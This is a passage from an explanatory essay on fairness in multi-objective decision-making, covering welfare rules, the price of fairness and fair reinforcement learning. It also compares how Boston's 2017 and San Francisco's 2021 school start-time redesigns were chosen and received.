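$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \quad \text{with } \log u_i \text{ in place of the fraction when } \alpha = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sum, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the Nash rule, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the worst-off rule. At the dam, plan A scores highest when $\alpha$ is below about 0.1, plan B between about 0.1 and 5, and plan C above that. Parties who disagree about how much equality to ask for might still agree on B.

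### Weights that go with rank

The *generalised Gini function* gives weights to positions instead of parties. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(N)}$, and computes

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,u_{(k)} \quad \text{with } w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_N \ge 0.$$

Whoever is worst off gets the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst off to best off, the plans score 41.5, 47.0 and 45.1, so B scores highest. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, C does. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the worst-off rule.

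*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the version with positive, strictly falling weights because it has three properties. The score rises when one party gains and nobody loses. It stays the same if two parties swap results. It also rises when a better-off party gives something to a worse-off one, provided the gift isn't so large that it merely reverses their positions.

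The second property is also the rule's main weakness, because parties are not always alike. A town of 20,000 people and a fishery with 30 boats would count equally. The operator could instead count every person as a party, but then the farmers and the fishery would have very little influence on a plain average.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require choosing weights. For each option, the method calculates the lowest score, the sum of the two lowest, the sum of the three lowest, and so on. It drops an option if another is at least as high on every sum and higher on at least one. For example, the option (8, 0) has the sums 0 and 8, so the method drops it in favor of (5, 3), which has the sums 3 and 8. The people responsible then choose from the remaining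 options.

At the dam, this test removes none of the plans. The sums are 20, 65 and 155 for A, 38, 88 and 153 for B, and 44, 89 and 137 for C, so each plan has a higher sum than each of the others in at least one position. The method is more useful with a long list of options, since it usually leaves far fewer than the Pareto test does. A setting called $\lambda$ makes it less strict. Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where it did better than common multi-objective methods, particularly when there were many objectives.

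### Fair on average or fair every time

The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party 5 on average, but in any single season one of them gets nothing. If the worst-off rule looks at the averages, the coin toss scores 5 and beats (4, 4). If it scores each season separately and then averages those scores, the coin toss gets 0 and (4, 4) wins. In symbols, the choice is between

$$\phi(\mathbb{E}[u]) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(u)]$$

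where $\phi$ is the social welfare function. For a weighted sum the two always agree, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out. For curved rules such as the product they can disagree completely. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that delivers more of both goals on average than its rival and still scores zero on every single run.

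Whether the objective should use long-run averages depends on what stakeholders experience. For a commuter who crosses the same junction 500 times a year, a short wait on Tuesday can make up for a long one on Monday, but a good long-run average does little to help a family whose house floods.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows how far policies can diverge. It simulates a firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicity levels of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker with skill $S$ absorbs $(1-S)$ times the task's toxicity level, plus random noise. Harm rises steeply around 25 units a day or 400 a month and then levels off.

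A program trained on daily harm mostly left each worker on the task that matched their skill. On that task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 in a month. A program trained on each month's total rotated the workers and kept everyone's total near 400, though some workers sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When the harm depended on long-run average exposure, the program rotated the two skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled one, who absorbs about 56 units each day on the most toxic task. A program trained on all three kinds of harm at once did this even more.

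The shape of the harm curve probably explains why the program sacrificed one worker. Once a worker is far over the limit, further exposure barely changes the score, so the program can protect the other two by exposing that worker more. A non-linear rule is therefore not necessarily fair. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences in results may come from the algorithms.

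Even within a single run, fairness can be checked at different moments. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) uses the example of 24 doughnuts for three children. If the first child gets the first eight, the second child the next eight and the third child the rest, the final count is fair, but the third child has spent two thirds of the time with nothing. *SCALES* (2022) makes the same comparison in a simulated health-subsidy programme with ten steps. A policy required to keep the average disparity under 4 did so but still exceeded 4 at some steps, which a limit at every step would have prevented.

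To be fair over a whole run, a controller also needs each party's running total as part of the state. In an example by Siddique, Li and Cao, one party has already received 10 and the other nothing, and the last decision is between giving them (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off party and 0.2 for the better-off one. A controller that scores only this decision gives the options 2 and 5, so it splits the gain evenly. A controller that includes past gains compares totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), scores them 10 and 7, and gives everything to the party that had nothing.

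### Harsanyi, Arrow and comparing welfare

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports the weighted sum. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in the sense of expected utility theory, so that each person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average score $u_i$. It also assumes that the planner's preferences are consistent in the same sense, and that whenever everyone agrees that one gamble is better than another, or that the two are equally good, the planner agrees too. Under these assumptions, the planner must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the $u_i$ with no negative weights, but the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

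The coin toss shows that a supporter of the worst-off rule has to give up either the planner's consistency or the rule about unanimous agreement. Applying the worst-off rule to each party's average gives a certain (10, 0) and a certain (0, 10) a score of zero each, but gives a coin toss between them a score of 5. This is inconsistent because a gamble between two equally good things should be just as good as either. Applying the rule to each outcome separately ranks (4, 4) above the coin toss, although both parties expect 5 from the coin toss and would rather have it.

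The economist Peter Diamond rejected Harsanyi's assumption that a planner should rank gambles by their expected utility. When only one of two people can have something, a coin toss gives both a fair chance, and Diamond thought a planner could reasonably prefer this to simply handing it to one of them. Amartya Sen objected that the utility scores Harsanyi adds together describe how people choose between gambles, and need not measure how well off they are.

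Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem applies to rules that rank three or more options using only the rankings of two or more people, who may rank the options in any way. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide, can produce a consistent overall ranking, follow any unanimous preference, and rank two options without regard to how people rank a third.

Majority voting can fail to pick a winner. At the dam, plan A wins because it beats both B and C by two parties to one. But if the fishery's score for A were 43 instead of 45, the fishery would prefer C to A. A majority would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no plan would beat both of the others.

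Arrow's theorem does not apply to the sum or the worst-off rule because both use the size of the scores and treat one party's points as comparable with another's. The comparison is essential, since Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when scores cannot be compared between people. Multiplying the scores does not require a common unit, but it does require a meaningful zero for each party.

Economists have long disputed whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show which was greater. Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in somebody else's position. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023), a planner can compare years of healthy life, minutes of delay and sums of money because these have a meaning of their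 own. Scores that only express preferences have no such meaning, so a planner may rescale them freely.

By this standard, traffic signals are the easier case, because everyone's waiting time is in seconds, even if a second matters more to some people than to others. The dam's scores for harvests, flood risk and fish have no such common unit. One remedy is to divide each party's scores by the best that party could get:

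| Plan | Farmers | Town | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On these numbers, B ranks first under the sum, the product and the worst-off rule. Suppose somebody then proposes a plan D that gives the town 100 and the other two parties 5 each. Plan D loses under all three rules, but adding it halves the town's share under every other plan, so A again has the highest sum instead of B. A party could therefore gain or lose from proposals that nobody means to carry out.

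The plain product avoids this problem but has another, which comes from a second impossibility result in the bargaining literature. Only the Nash rule satisfies the result's first four axioms (no waste, equal treatment, independence from units, and no influence from rejected options). But it sometimes violates a fifth: roughly, that a party should not end up worse off because the options have improved in its favour.

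### What fairness costs

In air traffic, fairness has kept efficient schedules on the shelf. Researchers had shown how to reduce the total cost of flight delays dramatically, but Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, report that most of these proposals were never put into practice, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. They define the *price of fairness* as the share of the highest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

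$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{highest total} - \text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest total}}$$

At the dam, choosing B with the product costs $(155-153)/155$, or 1.3%, and choosing C with the worst-off rule costs 11.6%.

For $n$ parties whose best possible scores are equal, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the price is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \;\text{ for the product} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \;\text{ for the worst-off rule.}$$

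| Parties | Product, at most | Worst-off rule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

An example with two parties shows where the 11.1% comes from. Suppose their scores can be (1, ½), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two. The highest total is 1.5, at (1, ½). The worst-off rule gives (⅔, ⅔) instead. The first party loses a third of a point so that the second can gain a sixth, and the total falls by 11.1%, to 1.33.

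The theorem also assumes that the options form a convex set, meaning the operator can mix any two of them. Without mixing, the share of the total given up can come close to 100%, even for two parties. For example, if the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the worst-off rule selects (4, 4) and gives up 20% of the total, which exceeds the limit for two parties. If the operator can alternate equally between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each party gets an average of 5 and the rule gives up nothing. The dam has three fixed plans and unequal best scores, so the limits in the table don't strictly apply to it.

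Cao and colleagues later tightened some of these results. For two parties with equal best scores, maximizing the product lowers the total score by at most 6.7% from its highest possible value. For parties with unequal best scores, they found that the loss is largest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little, which could easily happen at a dam with one large irrigation district and many small users.

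These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, studied sharing separate items among people who value them randomly and independently. If very high valuations are rare enough, the loss from using the worst-off rule shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people and items grow. With that many items, nearly everyone can have something they value highly. Opposed interests are a harder case, because the same full reservoir pleases the farmers and worries the town.

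### Learning a fair policy

Learning curved rules used to take many extra samples. A program has to estimate each party's average result from a limited number of runs, and putting a noisy estimate through a curved formula produces a biased score. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a suitable method can avoid most of the extra sampling. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the required precision, as in reinforcement learning with a single reward.

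Kim and colleagues' FairDICE learns from a fixed set of records, so it doesn't need to experiment on a live system. In one test, it learned from only 300 runs of random movement through a simulated building with three goals to visit. It favoured the nearest goal when trained to maximise the sum of the rewards from the three goals, but visited all three about equally when trained to maximise their product. Using the product reduced the total by about 5% and raised the score on Jain's index, a measure of equality that reaches 1 when everyone gets the same, from 0.50 to almost 1. On five simulated robot-control tasks with two goals each, FairDICE matched or beat the best result that other methods reached with any of 30 weight settings.

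Siddique, Li and Cao tested their Gini-based programs on balancing two animal species, gathering three kinds of resources, and advertising seven products. These programs had higher Gini scores than the standard methods in all three tests, and adding a memory of past rewards helped. However, they were trained to maximise that score, so the comparison favours them.

Another approach adjusts a trained policy's choices as it runs. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, train a small second network to estimate how each action would affect the Gini score, and use those estimates to make fairer actions more likely. An operator could respond to a new fairness requirement without retraining the main policy. In the two-species test, the adjusted policies had the most equal results and the highest minimum population.

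A harder test with four crops was less encouraging:

| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (PPO) | 700 | 0.01 |
| Same policy, adjusted as it runs | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini function from the start | 483 | 52.12 |

The adjustment raised the total by 15% but did almost nothing for the worst-off crop. Training on the Gini function helped that crop but reduced the total by 31%, and it worked with only one of the three learning algorithms. With the other two, the worst-off crop still got practically nothing. Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that fairness means applying the Gini function to average results, but the training rewards they derive add up to the average of the Gini scores for individual runs. These two quantities can differ whenever results vary from run to run, as they did for the coin toss.

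Islam and Li's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) is the closest of these experiments to a working public service. It simulates 18 intersections in Colorado Springs without traffic lights, where self-driving cars decide when to enter and the human drivers behind them follow. Each self-driving car gets a reward for clearing its own queue, minus 0.5 times a measure of collision risk and 0.2 times the variance of the queues on all eight approaches. The variance term is meant to protect drivers on quiet side roads.

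Average waits fell by 20–53% compared with the baselines. Islam and Li also measured the longest time for which any approach had average waits of more than a minute, which fell by 60–86%. With 90% self-driving cars, that time was 139.5 seconds, 63% less than with an earlier learned controller that had no fairness term. It was longer still with ordinary traffic lights, but they were a weak baseline, since at least one approach was stuck for the whole 500 seconds of measurement.

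Variance is a risky measure of fairness because it captures only how unequal the queues are. Queues of two and six cars have a variance of 4, while two queues of six cars have a variance of zero. A controller penalized only for variance could therefore improve its score by making the shorter queue longer. In Islam and Li's reward, only the term for clearing a controller's own queue counteracts this incentive, so the balance between the two terms again depends on a weight.

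## Who should set the priorities, and how?

Every rule for combining opposed interests requires someone to choose a number, such as a weight or a guaranteed minimum. Poudel and colleagues chose theirs by experiment, which is a sensible way to get stable training but gives little basis for deciding whose time matters more.

A public body can set such numbers in other ways. Experts can price every effect and add up the prices. The people affected can state their preferences, and a program can learn weights from them. Officials who answer to the public can also look through many good plans and pick one. School timetables are a useful case for comparing these methods because Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to redesign theirs, but only San Francisco put its new timetable into service.

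### Putting a price on every effect

Cost-benefit analysis values each effect of a plan in money, usually by what the people affected would pay to have it or accept as compensation for it. It recommends the plan with the highest total, so it is a weighted sum with prices as the weights.

The best case for letting experts set the priorities is that they can measure effects that nobody can see in their own household. Heissel and Norris studied students who moved across a time-zone boundary in Florida, where schools on either side open at similar clock times but up to an hour apart relative to sunrise. *Not So Apolitical, After All*, in Education Next, reports that students who gained an hour of morning light did noticeably better in state tests, but only if they had gone through puberty. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) cites an estimate that early high-school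 starts could cost the American economy more than $80 billion over ten years. Such an estimate also includes families who never come to a meeting.

The main objection to adding up costs and benefits in money is that the total doesn't show who bears the costs. Richer people can pay more for the same benefit, so a flood plan based on property values protects the expensive houses first. An analyst can give a poor household's dollar more weight than a rich one's, but somebody then has to decide how much more.

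Whoever sets the objective must also decide whose costs to count. Boston's school district expected its new timetable to free as much as $18 million for classrooms. *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (WBUR, 2017) quotes a father who said it could cost parents thousands of dollars more for after-school care. If 6,000 families had each paid $3,000 more, they would have lost as much as the district hoped to gain, and the district's budget would still have shown a saving.

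In 2011 the economists Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff recommended later start times for high schools as a reform with an impressive return on investment. According to Education Next, they also thought it less likely than bigger reforms to be "politically controversial".

### Learning priorities from people's answers

A program can learn weights by showing people pairs of plans. A common method assumes that the probability of somebody choosing plan A over plan B is

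$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i^A - x_i^B)}}$$

where $x_i$ is a plan's result on concern $i$, and then finds the weights $w_i$ that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose one signal plan saves each pedestrian five seconds and another saves each driver ten. A person who picks either plan equally often is counting a second of pedestrian waiting twice as much as a second of driver waiting.

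In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities by comparing possible recipients. The models rank the possible recipients of each donation, and a Borda count combines the rankings by awarding points for each place.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to win votes. People played an investment game for money, and the system learned how to share out the proceeds. Its scheme reduced the initial inequality between players, paid little to free riders, and won a majority of votes against schemes designed by humans.

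The best reasons to ask people what the priorities should be are that they know things about their own lives that no expert can assess, and that they may accept a result more readily if they had a part in it. But the outcome depends heavily on how they are asked and how their answers are counted. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI systems generally in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Whoever trains a system on human feedback has to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine conflicting answers.

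If each party at the invented dam has one vote, the majority chooses plan A, which is the worst plan for the town. One vote per person would let the town's 20,000 people outvote everybody else and choose plan B, the worst for the fishery. Koster and colleagues' result has a similar limit. In their game, one richer player often faced three poorer ones, so a scheme that moved money towards the poorer players could win the vote. The same training might have favoured the rich if they had been in the majority. Guaranteed minimums can protect a minority, but the majority may also get to vote on those minimums.

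People can also answer strategically. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, unless one person always decides. Boston's survey on school start times shows how this could work. The district asked parents and staff to score each time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7, then rescaled each person's scores so that their favourite time got 1 and their least favourite got 0. A parent's honest scores might be 7 for 8:30, 6 for 8:00 and 1 for 7:00, which puts 8:30 ahead of 8:00 by 0.17 after rescaling. By scoring 8:00 at 1 instead, the parent could widen that gap to 1.

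Survey results also depend on who responds. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. The district counted a parent's answer twice as much as a staff member's. To keep a few replies from deciding a school's score, the researchers added three imaginary parents with average views to every school, so a school where three real parents replied got half its parent score from the rest of the city. These adjustments are sensible, but they give answers weights that no respondent chose.

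A project in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, tries to correct more systematically for people who don't respond. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to redraw 67 boundaries for more than 50,000 students. The objective has four terms: shorter journeys, a better mix of richer and poorer students, stable paths from one school to the next, and compact boundaries. The team set the weights using over 8,000 survey responses, adjusted because some groups responded at higher rates than others. In a typical adjustment of this kind, if a group makes up 40% of families but sends 20% of the responses, each of its responses counts double. That works if the group's members who didn't reply agree with those who did, which the survey responses alone can't establish.

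Community members and officials in Winston-Salem also helped choose the four terms. Choosing the terms probably matters more than choosing the weights, because a concern without a term gets no weight, however many people share it.

### Looking at plans first

People asked for their priorities may not know them until they see a plan. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, found this when San Francisco set out to divide the city into school zones. The aims were diverse schools, short journeys and predictable school places. Stakeholders struggled to list their constraints in advance because many depended on local details, such as a highway or a hill, and people often noticed a conflict between goals only once they saw a map.

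Their method therefore has a solver draw zones that meet the current constraints. Stakeholders look at the map and revise the constraints, and the solver draws again. The maps also show the trade-offs. In simulations, six large zones reduced the number of high-poverty schools compared with the current policy. Eighteen small zones did not reduce segregation but tended to keep children closer to home.

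Officials can use the same approach to choose among *near-optimal* plans, meaning those whose cost is within some margin of the lowest the solver can find. In Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues found a timetable that would need only 450 buses. A 5% margin would admit every timetable that needs up to 472, and those timetables might differ a great deal in which schools' start times they change and by how much. The main advantages of this method are that officials can use knowledge that nobody wrote into the formula, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. The main objection is that whoever generates the plans decides which ones officials can consider. With a 5% margin, officials would never see a timetable that needs 500 buses, even if most residents would gladly have paid for it.

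Few parents can write a constraint for a solver, but language models may help. A talk by Lo, also called *Optimization Meets Participation*, describes using them to translate between what stakeholders say and the constraints in the optimisation. This approach has supported preliminary discussions about San Francisco's zones, and it could allow people who don't use spreadsheets to take part.

A translation can also add decisions the speaker never made. Suppose a father says that his daughter shouldn't have to get up at five. A language model could turn this into a rule that her school opens no earlier than 8:00, the same rule for every elementary school, or a penalty that grows as opening times get earlier. The first version helps one school, the second could require many more buses, and the third might change nothing if the penalty's weight is small. If the father sees the timetable each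 version produces, he might notice that the model's choice isn't what he meant.

### Boston rewrites its timetable

Boston Public Schools has about 54,000 students and the most expensive school transport in the United States. In April 2017 it invited outside teams to solve its bus-routing problem. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, who also co-wrote *The Price of Fairness*, and his students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin at MIT. Their program routed 25,000 students in 30 minutes, a task that took human planners 3,000 hours, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an account from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

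The program's routes needed 530 buses, down from 650 for the manual routes. To keep the transition smooth, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year. That still saved about $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

The harder problem was deciding when each school should start. A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart, so the district staggers them. Most of the start times dated from 1990, when the district promised to rotate them every five years but never did. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00. Disadvantaged students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

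Bertsimas and colleagues wrote the choice of times as a weighted sum of many objectives:

$$\min \sum_k w_k \sum_{S,\,t,\,S',\,t'} c^{\,k}_{S,t,S',t'}\; z_{S,t,S',t'}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if school $S$ starts at time $t$ and school $S'$ at time $t'$, and 0 otherwise. The number $c^{\,k}$ is the cost of that combination under objective $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the district gives that objective. Each school must get exactly one time. The costs apply to pairs of schools because a bus can serve two schools only if it has time to drive between them. This form also covers objectives about single schools, such as a penalty for a high school that opens before 8:00 or for moving a school away from its current time. It can also include an equity term that squares the difference between the average costs for two groups of schools.

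The team setting Boston's school start times first tried to take into account what people said they wanted. A survey reached 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff, and times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. But there was little agreement even within schools. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports that at one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it among only 76 answers. Each extra point of average satisfaction could also require dozens more buses.

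The district therefore dropped the satisfaction score and used broader aims from its consultation. It wanted to have more high-school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary students finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs students, and move money from buses to classrooms, and to do all of this equitably. In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a policy that made these the objectives for future timetables.

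The times for individual schools came out on 7 December. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools, or 84%, would get new times. The plan did very well against the stated aims. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 fell from 33% to 15%.

The plan also appeared to be fairer. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, 39% of white students started then, and they were the only group for whom that was the most common slot. The parents' group QUEST drew the opposite conclusion from the district's analysis, arguing in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that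 Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00. Both accounts could be right if they cover different ages, since the plan moved many high schools later and many elementary schools earlier.

The change would make seventeen schools open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR. At one elementary school, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. The Henderson School, which teaches children with complex medical needs alongside other children, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse, and her family already needed almost two hours to leave the house.

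A petition against the plan collected more than 8,000 signatures. About 80 people testified against it, and protesters at a School Committee meeting carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. Boston kept the bus routing program, which was in its third year in 2019. The program drew up a master schedule each summer and staff adjusted it by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). The School Committee's policy also remained in effect, so Boston had approved objectives but no timetable based on them.

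### What went wrong in Boston?

One possibility is that the formula gave disruption too little weight. In his letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang wrote that the new times had disrupted family schedules more "than we intended". Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for change among the options they explored with the district, but stability was not one of the main objectives in the approved policy. Those objectives also included no penalty for opening an elementary school at 7:15, but they did penalise late finishes, which a very early start helps to avoid.

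The formula for such a penalty would have mattered as much as its weight. If the penalty is the number of minutes by which a school's start time moves, one two-hour move adds as much as four half-hour moves. If it is the square of the minutes, the two-hour move adds four times as much as the four half-hour moves together, so the solver would tend to spread the change across schools. A one-hour limit would have ruled out the 22 largest moves. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) likewise notes that the team could have added constraints against extreme cases.

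The Henderson School suggests a related mistake. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. Such a promise is closer to a constraint, but the formula treated priority for special-needs students as a preference score, which other terms could outweigh.

Keeping start times more stable would have meant giving up some of the gains. Chang told the protesters that meaningful change was impossible without affecting most schools, according to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). Goodman thinks more stability would have meant less equity, because the old times were unfair. A new run with a heavier penalty on change could have shown how much of the gain would remain. The district initially said it would use the delay to adjust the weights and constraints, but by 2019 the start times still hadn't changed.

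Another explanation is that the consultation hid what the plan would do to individual families. The district held 17 events and counted about 20,000 people as engaged, but more than 10,000 of those were website views. The survey asked how people felt about each start time, but not which trade-offs they would accept. Few parents understood that starting high schools later meant starting elementary schools earlier, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018).

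This explains the timing well. The objectives passed unanimously, and the petition appeared on the night when families could look up their own school. It is less clear whether better information would have saved the plan. Ito believes that people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. He had himself co-signed an article critical of the changes, then changed his mind after the MIT team explained them. But unlike Ito, who was judging the timetable for the whole city, the protesters were judging its effect on their own mornings, so earlier information might only have brought the protests forward.

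The last explanation is that the losers would have objected to any plan. The survey partly supports this, because every start time had opponents. The protesters were also unrepresentative of the city. The team showed Ito a photograph in which nearly all of them were white, while about 15% of the district's students are white. Families who stood to gain from the plan had less reason to turn up.

Yet some objections were specific to this plan. Many angry parents told WBUR that they supported later start times for high schools but didn't see why their own school's hours had to change so much. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee, two civil-rights organisations, also supported later high school start times. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, they argue that spreading start times equally is not enough for equity, because families don't all have the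 same resources to adapt when school hours change. They asked for a version that did less harm to students' jobs and to the care of younger siblings. A different timetable could have addressed at least some of these concerns.

The best supported of these explanations is therefore that disruption was given too little weight, and the consultation helps to explain why the district found this out so late. Any plan would have met some opposition, but its size and breadth depended on how many schools moved and by how much.

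### San Francisco looks for a good-enough plan

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own start times. A state law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by July 2022. The schools were teaching online and planned to reopen fully in August 2021, so the district could design a new schedule from scratch.

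In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) conclude that officials know the aims and limits of a school system but can't solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the aims and limits. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. If officials have to ask the researchers for every new timetable, both teams spend much of their time waiting. The researchers' mathematical model of this situation suggests that making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster.

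They began with a rough estimate of transport costs, which was enough to rule out timetables that would exceed the bus budget and cut the time for each run from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. This let them narrow more than a septillion (10²⁴) possible timetables down to a few thousand that were good enough and differed from one another. They put these into a Google spreadsheet, where officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about and got the best remaining options, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. Officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and the disruption to existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

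Boston's district had also picked one of several scenarios, after the MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for its officials. In San Francisco, the officials did more of the exploring themselves, and they could add a constraint when they saw a timetable they knew wouldn't work.

The district replaced as many as 19 start times with three: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The 50-minute gaps let one bus serve three schools. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finish at the same time, which makes joint training for teachers easier. The new timetable took effect in August 2021 and covers all 133 schools. The district first expected to save about $3 million a year, but Delarue and colleagues put the saving at more than $5 million.

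In spring 2022 the district invited families and staff at elementary schools and combined elementary and middle schools to take a voluntary survey. INFORMS reports that the survey covered nearly 28,000 people and that a majority approved of the changes. The survey was a fairly demanding test in one respect, because it left out the high schools, whose students stood to gain the most sleep.

The approval was mild, though. Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster, analyses 6,304 responses and finds an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral. The larger figure may count the people invited, since response rates ranged from under 10% to almost 50% at different schools. Parents whose school got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for a second choice and 1.84 for a third. Black families averaged 2.98 and Asian families 3.41. Adjusting for who had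 replied changed the overall average by no more than 0.04. Some families in San Francisco lost out too, but the timetable stayed in place.

### Two cities and many differences

It is tempting to credit the spreadsheet, and it may well have helped. But a good deal else differed between the two cities:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 105 of 125 | 79 of 127 |
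| Largest changes | 22 schools, by two hours or more | 15 schools, by an hour or more |
| State law requiring later high schools | No | Yes |
| School routines before the change | Normal | Disrupted by the pandemic |
| Notice to families | About nine months | Under twelve weeks |
| Result | Withdrawn after 15 days | In service |

The San Francisco counts come from the district's own announcement (SFUSD, 2021), which breaks down the changes for 127 schools. Fewer schools changed their start times than in Boston, and most of those that did moved by less than an hour. This is consistent with the idea that disruption caused the Boston plan to fail, but it doesn't show that the method of choosing produced the smaller changes. San Francisco's old start times may already have been closer to optimal by the solver's criteria.

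The law also mattered, because it required San Francisco to change its older students' timetable whatever parents thought, while opponents in Boston could hope to keep the old one. San Francisco's families had also not used their normal school timetable for over a year, so they had less of a routine to defend. San Francisco gave families much less notice than Boston did, so the amount of notice can't explain the difference.

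Delarue and Martin had also changed by the time they came to San Francisco, because they had been through the failure in Boston. A survey can't compare how satisfied families were in the two cities, because Boston's timetable was never used. A fairer test would randomly assign officials in similar districts under the same law to receive either a single recommended timetable or a few thousand to explore.

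## How should the objective treat what the system cannot control?

The scores for the three dam plans were averages over many wet and dry years. Averaging is a choice about how to handle variable rainfall, and people who agree on every weight may still prefer a different one.

### Rain, drivers and other agencies

Rain and heat are exogenous, meaning the system does not affect them, however far ahead the operator looks. Other people's choices are exogenous only in the short term, because drivers who find a route quicker this month may use it more often next month.

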